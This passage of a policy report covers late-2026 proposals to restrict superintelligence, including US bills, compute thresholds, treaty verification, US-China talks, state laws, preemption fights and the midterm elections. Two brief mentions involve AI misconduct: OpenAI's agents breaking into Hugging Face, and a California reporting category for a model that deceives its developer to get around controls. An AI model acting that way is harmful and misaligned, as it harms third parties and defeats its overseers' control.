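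### Leaving the decision to an official

A law can also avoid most of these definitions by giving an official the power to decide which models to restrict. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would also require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models.

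Under such a law, Congress doesn't need to predict the danger, and the order can cover an unreleased model. But the word "imminent" excludes a model that will probably help to build something uncontrollable next year, and by the time the risk is imminent, an order may be too late. Officials also have to know about the problem, so they could have stopped the Hugging Face attack with an emergency order only if OpenAI had noticed it and told them in time.

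Amodei's version would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk". This standard allows the government to act earlier but also gives officials more room to be arbitrary, so he wants a well-defined procedure. Lifland accepts that disputes are unavoidable but thinks the government should have the power anyway, since the alternative is to let companies judge the risks of their own products.

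In late 2026, Congress had several such proposals before it or on the way.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, then require approval | Casar was still campaigning for it on 30 November. |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders | It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. |
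| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Khanna was still planning to introduce it on 18 November. |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu) | Require a way to shut systems down, and let the secretary of homeland security order it after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu was planning to push for it in November. |
| SAFE AI Act (Mark Warner) | Have a federal standards institute lead the testing of models, and prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls | Warner proposed it as part of a wider framework in July. |

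Casar's comment comes from Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and the other entries come from Crowell & Moring. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in the next Congress, but the firm expects divided government to leave the fate of all these proposals uncertain.

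### Does a law need an agreed definition?

A common objection to banning superintelligence is that no one can define it. If a law bans superintelligence without defining it, a careful developer can't know how to obey. If the law lists every ability that might be dangerous, it may outlaw useful software. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and a defendant facing a possible 20-year sentence would have good reason to ask them to.

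Legislatures have dealt with similar problems before, such as defining when someone is too drunk to drive. No definition is perfect, because people with the same blood alcohol level drive very differently. Most American states make it an offence to drive with a level of 0.08% or more, which is easy to prove. They also have a general offence of driving while impaired, which covers dangerous drivers below that level.

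Chemists invent new substances faster than officials can list them, so since 1986 US drug law has also covered substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that prosecutors must show that defendants knew what they were dealing with, which made the vague wording less likely to catch people unawares. An AI law could likewise reserve prison for people who knew that a system met the definition, or who avoided testing it so that they would not know.

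Police forces have tested millions of drivers, so they know roughly how much more dangerous a driver is at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Nobody has that kind of evidence about a perplexity of 2.0 or 10²⁵ operations, so any number in an AI law would start as an informed guess, and an agency would have to revise it often.

A compute threshold can be imprecise if crossing it only triggers a safety test, because the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly included loses some money and a few weeks. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide which models to test before training ends, and use the test results to decide whether a model needs a delay or a licence. A dangerous model trained with little compute would still escape the first check, which is a reason to require incident reports from all developers.

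The objection that the definition is unclear is much stronger when a mistake means dissolving a company or sending someone to prison. Sanders and Casar would attach those penalties to a definition that may already cover products on the market. So Congress would at least have to decide whether a machine must "match" or "exceed" humans, and specify which humans.

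## Could such a law be enforced across borders?

Even a well-drafted American ban would mostly bind developers in the United States. A company could move its work abroad, or a foreign competitor could carry on. Stopping superintelligence everywhere would take an agreement between governments that distrust one another and would want to check each other's compliance. Inspectors could probably detect the largest training runs, because these need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Small runs, copied models and better algorithms would be much harder to police.

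### What an inspector could observe

AI chips are probably the easiest thing to count, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest circuits. An inspector could use production and sales records to estimate how many chips each country should have.

Some chips would still go missing. In November, US authorities were investigating a chip industry executive for possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China is also trying to develop its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the country is "probably many years behind". If China catches up, other governments will have no sales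 records for much of its chip supply.

Large data centres also use enough power to be noticed. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling can roughly double that. A data centre with 10,000 of them uses about 14 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the cooling equipment, and the grid operator knows about the load. But a power meter alone can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

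To check whether a developer has broken the law, an inspector needs records from inside the company, such as the training code, the data, and copies of the model saved during training. A developer could forge these, so it helps to question the staff as well. Many engineers work on a large training run, and any of them might report a violation.

### Six layers of checks

The most detailed plan for combining such evidence comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Under their plan, an inspection might go like this:

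1. The developer declares which models it trained in a data centre, and with what code and data.
2. Inspectors repeat parts of the training on a small computer cluster that both sides trust, and check that they get matching results.
3. They run whatever safety tests the agreement requires on the declared models.
4. They estimate how much computing the whole data centre did, and check that the declared work accounts for it.
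5. They look for data centres and collections of chips that nobody declared.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of evidence for these steps. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips that log the chips' activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to evade all of them.

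The fourth step needs very precise measurement. A data centre that runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5%, the developer could hide 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a fairly capable model.

In July 2025, engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the technical layers, and Baker and colleagues warned that cheats could probably get round them until research made substantial progress. Governments could set up the three human layers sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal, well-rehearsed staff. Companies would also worry about inspectors stealing their models, so the devices have to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets.

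### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, has written a treaty that would need this kind of inspection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
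|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Illegal |
| Training with more than 10²² operations but within those limits | Legal if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Legal without approval |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Legal only in a declared and monitored facility |

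Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list.

The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, but the treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build such an AI. A prosecutor or inspector would therefore only need to prove the number of operations used in training.

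The two limits on chips and training also reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s can perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an undeclared cluster of that size would take:

- 10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach the level that requires approval
- a hundred times as long, or about two years, to reach the banned level.

In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed during training.

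These limits are strict. The treaty would forbid anyone to train another model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would let companies keep running most existing models.

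The draft gives both the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions, and either country's inspectors could stop a medium-sized training run in the other. These powers might reassure both governments, but each could also use them to hold back the other's industry. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could take unspecified further steps to disrupt a project. After a false alarm, a government might sabotage a data centre that was doing nothing wrong.

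Scher and colleagues think the treaty would have been technically sufficient in late 2025 but acknowledge that no government had the political will to adopt it.

### What would escape notice

A developer could evade the limit on clusters by spreading the work across many small sites. A hundred undeclared sites with 16 H100s each would cost around $50 million for the chips and could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week at full speed. If slow connections between the sites cut the speed to a tenth, the job would still take about ten weeks. The draft forbids this, because chips working together count as one cluster wherever they are. But each site would use no more electricity than a restaurant kitchen, so inspectors would probably have to rely on chip sales, internet traffic or an informant to find them.

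Copied weights are even harder to control. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released the weights of many for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using those copies. The limit they propose on further training would only make it harder to improve the copied models much. A spy or thief could also carry away a newer model's weights on a few hard drives.

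Better algorithms would undermine these limits, as they would any fixed compute threshold. If they reduce the operations needed by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after three years inspectors would need to monitor clusters of 16 / 3³ ≈ 0.6 H100s, less than a single chip, for the same assurance. Progress also sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, produced a sevenfold saving by itself.

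For this reason the draft also bans some research. Its writers say they dislike doing so, but see no alternative if the treaty is to last. They think inspectors could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. I find this the least convincing part of the plan. Ideas are harder to inspect than chips, because a researcher can have one at home and tell nobody. Monitoring the people with the right skills may also stop being useful once AI systems can do the research.

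The treaty may already be out of date for a related reason. Scher and colleagues wrote that governments needed to act before anyone had trained an AI able to cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how people *run* models, which would require more intrusive inspections. Given METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, a treaty signed now would probably need those controls.

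### Have people restricted dangerous technologies in time?

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies before, and people who think such an agreement is possible often cite this. How well those restrictions worked depended heavily on the technology.

**Recombinant DNA.** In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end their moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, and to rule out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976. It relaxed most of them within a few years because the feared accidents hadn't happened.

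Biologists complied easily because they gave up only some time and convenience, and most of them depended on public grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the technique on two patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without the required approval, he lost research funding. AI also has few leading developers, but private investors fund them, so they can't be stopped by withholding grants. A short pause with a promise of resuming would resemble Asilomar, but a ban on superintelligence would require companies to give up what they were founded to build.

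After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning. A Council of Europe protocol, the first binding international ban, opened for signature in 1998. Countries failed to agree on a worldwide treaty because they disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, even without a binding worldwide treaty.

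Restrictions on human cloning are the best example of people restricting a technology before it caused harm. But hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, the procedure was very unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts), and no country would have gained money or military power from it. None of this is true of AI. A related case suggests that a ban can also miss a determined individual. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and the authorities found out too late to prevent it. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

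**Nuclear weapons.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bombs. It has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme while a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

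A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities that leave physical traces. Advanced chips are similarly hard to make, which is the best reason to think that inspectors could enforce a limit on large training runs. But people can copy a trained model, unlike uranium. AI chips also have many ordinary uses, so many more people own them and have reasons to want more.

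The nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons and offered the rest help with nuclear energy, whereas a superintelligence ban would mainly restrict the two countries in the lead. The ban would have to work better than the treaty, too. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons in more than 50 years, which is a fairly good record, but one failure would be too many for people who expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone.

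**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union ratified it and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

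Cheating was easy because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a laboratory can be small enough to hide. AI chips also have both permitted and forbidden uses, since the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. Small training runs could be hidden too, but the largest data centres would be much harder to hide. Pasechnik's case supports the plan to rely on staff reports, but it also shows how long a government might have to wait for one. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected that system in 2001.

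People gave up little by obeying the rules on DNA and cloning, while the nuclear treaty included inspections and offered something in return. A treaty on AI would require governments and companies to give up much more, so it would need strong inspections and probably a generous offer in return, such as shared access to the benefits of permitted AI.

### What the United States and China have agreed

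Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. In 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first dialogue took place during trade talks in September.

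After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. The name can mislead because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

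The planned US-China channel is meant for emergencies, but even that depends on binding domestic rules that don't yet exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. He thinks the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country.

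In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the next session as upcoming. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place.

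Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The rule would be useful, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule also concerns the use of AI, so it wouldn't restrict what anyone builds.

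Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These export controls are a binding rule that one country already enforces across borders. They may slow China's AI companies, but they also give China more reason to build a chip industry that foreigners can't inspect, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

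### The United Nations and the G20

China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can impose rules. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has also said that he and Xi both want regulations, so it is unclear what he would accept.

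Britain is trying a different forum. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a compact on AI while Britain leads it in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he wants:

- people keep control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong
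- developers disclose risks and report incidents
- independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks
- the public benefits from AI, for example through medicine.

None of the four is a ban or a limit on training. AISI plans to propose technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, but the leaders wouldn't sign the compact until their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

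The compact would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form it would take, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The G20's record suggests that it wouldn't be binding. *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents and found that members consistently described AI as a matter for cooperation, never as a race. But the principles they adopted in 2019 were explicitly non-binding and did not stop the race.

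A voluntary agreement can still lead to law. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's leadership of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis to push for stricter financial regulation. The G20 leaders later endorsed common standards for how much capital banks must hold, and individual countries wrote them into their own laws. Common standards for incident reports and independent testing could become law in a similar way. Limits on training would take longer and be harder to achieve, because each country would want to see the others' data centres before it closed down its own projects.

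Scher and colleagues expect progress towards their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. The incident channel and Burnham's four safeguards would fit that first stage. Inspectors with the power to stop a training run would come much later, and no government is reported to have proposed them in these talks.

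## Which binding rules exist, and what has held back the rest?

While governments discuss international rules, several already have their own binding rules for the most capable models. These laws mostly require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. None forbids building AGI or superintelligence.

### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it made the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also test it for dangers, reduce the ones it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break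 these rules, and to make them restrict or withdraw a model.

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so states have written the main rules in the United States. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, like both of these, is a transparency measure.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Highest fine |
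|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
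| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models, and companies using AI in sensitive areas such as health care | Assess and manage risks, label AI-generated content | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

A company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but no more than $1 million per violation in California.

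Unusually, SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, which used to be only a promise. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it may not have covered the attack. Most of the incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack hurt nobody. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It's debatable whether the attack meets those conditions.

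These laws also put few limits on creating a model. The EU's act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold. The act mostly wouldn't apply to a company that built an AGI and used it only inside its own offices in California. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exclude developers that don't offer their models to the public in China. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but they don't need the state's permission to build or use those models.

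### What two governors stopped

Two state legislatures have voted for stricter rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut down a large model in place before they began training it, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security.

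The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, contained a similar ban on releasing such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law closely follows SB 53 and does not include the ban.

Governors Newsom of California and Hochul of New York are both Democrats, so opposition from Republicans in Washington can't be the only reason stricter rules are missing. Both states kept the duty to publish and report.

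### A promise at the White House

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and assign responsibility to a board committee.

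The accord asks for an independent audit, which SB 53 doesn't require, but no authority can fine a company for ignoring the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a signatory that lied about its auditor, but probably not against one that openly withdrew. The accord also doesn't limit what anyone builds.

### A majority with other priorities

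Polls have found for years that about two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI. They haven't got it partly because very few of them rank AI among their top issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose their two most important issues from a list. Only 4% chose AI, compared with 46% for the cost of living and 29% for political corruption.

In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be among them. Senators therefore had little reason in the spring of 2026 to fear losing votes by ignoring AI.

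On 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, with 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

In another NBC poll, taken in October, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, but that poll asked a different question. A voter can have only one most important issue but any number of major factors. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that both polls show the issue growing, since nobody would have named data centres in 2024. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that voters' top concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of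 democracy.

### Did voters mean AGI?

News reports disagree on what the exit poll asked about. Lau and colleagues describe it as "AI and data centers", Reason as "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin as data centres, which 23% of voters called crucial and 33% a major factor. If the last two descriptions are right, the combined 56% mainly measures opinion about the data centres themselves. Even if the first is right, the poll didn't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction.

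Most of the other evidence points to concern about the data centres themselves. In the same exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. Reason reports that voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity prices. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and rising energy prices.

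Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centres. Voters took the restrictive side in all but one, though Reason says all but two. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

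Some of these local measures are binding, and they affect the creation of AI indirectly, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre. But they weren't designed to control what anyone trains, and analysts quoted by Free Press Journal think the projects might move to other states.

The role of data centres in the result can also be overstated. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) polled 3,000 midterm voters and found that inflation and the cost of living motivated them most. Health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its plausible explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out.

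Voters were thinking about more than buildings. Two-thirds said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, spoke in his victory speech about tech leaders who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring.

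These victories show that a candidate can take such positions and still win, at least in a very good year for Democrats, but not that the positions won the votes. The election is strong evidence that voters want limits on data centres, decent evidence that they distrust the AI industry, and weak evidence of what they think about AGI.

Congress's first big move after the election followed the same priorities. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, with support from both parties, to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the energy costs of data centres, Crowell & Moring reports.

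### What the money bought

The AI industry spent heavily on the midterm elections, but so did people who want it regulated. Leading the Future, partly funded by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, favours light federal regulation. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules, and Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

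| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 17 | 48 |
| How many of them won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

These figures come from NDTV Profit. The difference in success rates is less impressive than it looks because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

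The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though the side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much, so his defeat is poor evidence that industry money decides elections. Other legislators may still have concluded from it that sponsoring an AI law would make them a target.

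The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future, the group that made it. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Darline Graham, a Republican senator the group supported in South Carolina, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

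Money probably matters more after an election. A federal bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so an opponent only has to stop it at one of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman told NDTV Profit that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A group can block a law with a few dozen friendly members, but it needs hundreds to pass one.

### Washington against the states

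The longest fight has been over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). After that defeat, supporters of preemption turned to the president.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal efforts to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. The same order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state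 AI laws.

None of these is an act of Congress. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law, and no court has yet endorsed the administration's theory. But pressure can work without a court victory. In May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to give people notice. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change.

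In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so the dispute did not obviously hurt him with his party's voters.

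Companies that want preemption have a reasonable complaint. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumed rather than measured.

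The complaint is much weaker for frontier models, because New York copied most of California's approach and only a few rich companies have to obey both laws.

Preemption has also made a federal law harder to pass, because it divides people who might otherwise agree on safety rules. A bipartisan draft in June combined federal rules with a three-year freeze on state rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In response, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

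A possible compromise is "floor" preemption, under which Congress sets a minimum and states may go further. Suppose a federal law gave companies 15 days to report an accident. New York would lose its 72-hour deadline under full preemption but keep it under a floor, which would override only weaker state rules, such as a 30-day deadline. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act this way. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him.

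A federal floor is better for people who want strict rules, but it gives the industry little reason to support the bill. Companies that have to follow New York's rules anyway gain hardly anything from a second, federal set.

### Who gets to write the bill?

Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. AI affects trade, defence, health, energy and employment, so many committee chairs can claim part of it. On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked them to consider forming a select committee on AI and banning recursive self-improvement.

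His colleagues showed little enthusiasm for the committee. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV, reports that Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see details first. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health and labour, didn't immediately endorse it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

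Chris Van Hollen, one of the two candidates for leader, supported a joint congressional committee. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected his opponent, Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he thinks of the idea.

Schumer has tried to organise the Senate's work on AI before. In 2023 he held nine private forums where technology executives and others briefed senators, and a working group then recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data all failed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the private forums, which left the public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning the negotiations.

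Both explanations could be true, but secrecy can't explain much of the inaction since then, when Republicans controlled both chambers and focused mostly on innovation. Committee rivalry seems a smaller obstacle than either party control or the veto, but it can delay a bill by months, which matters more when AI is changing this fast.

### What divided government allows

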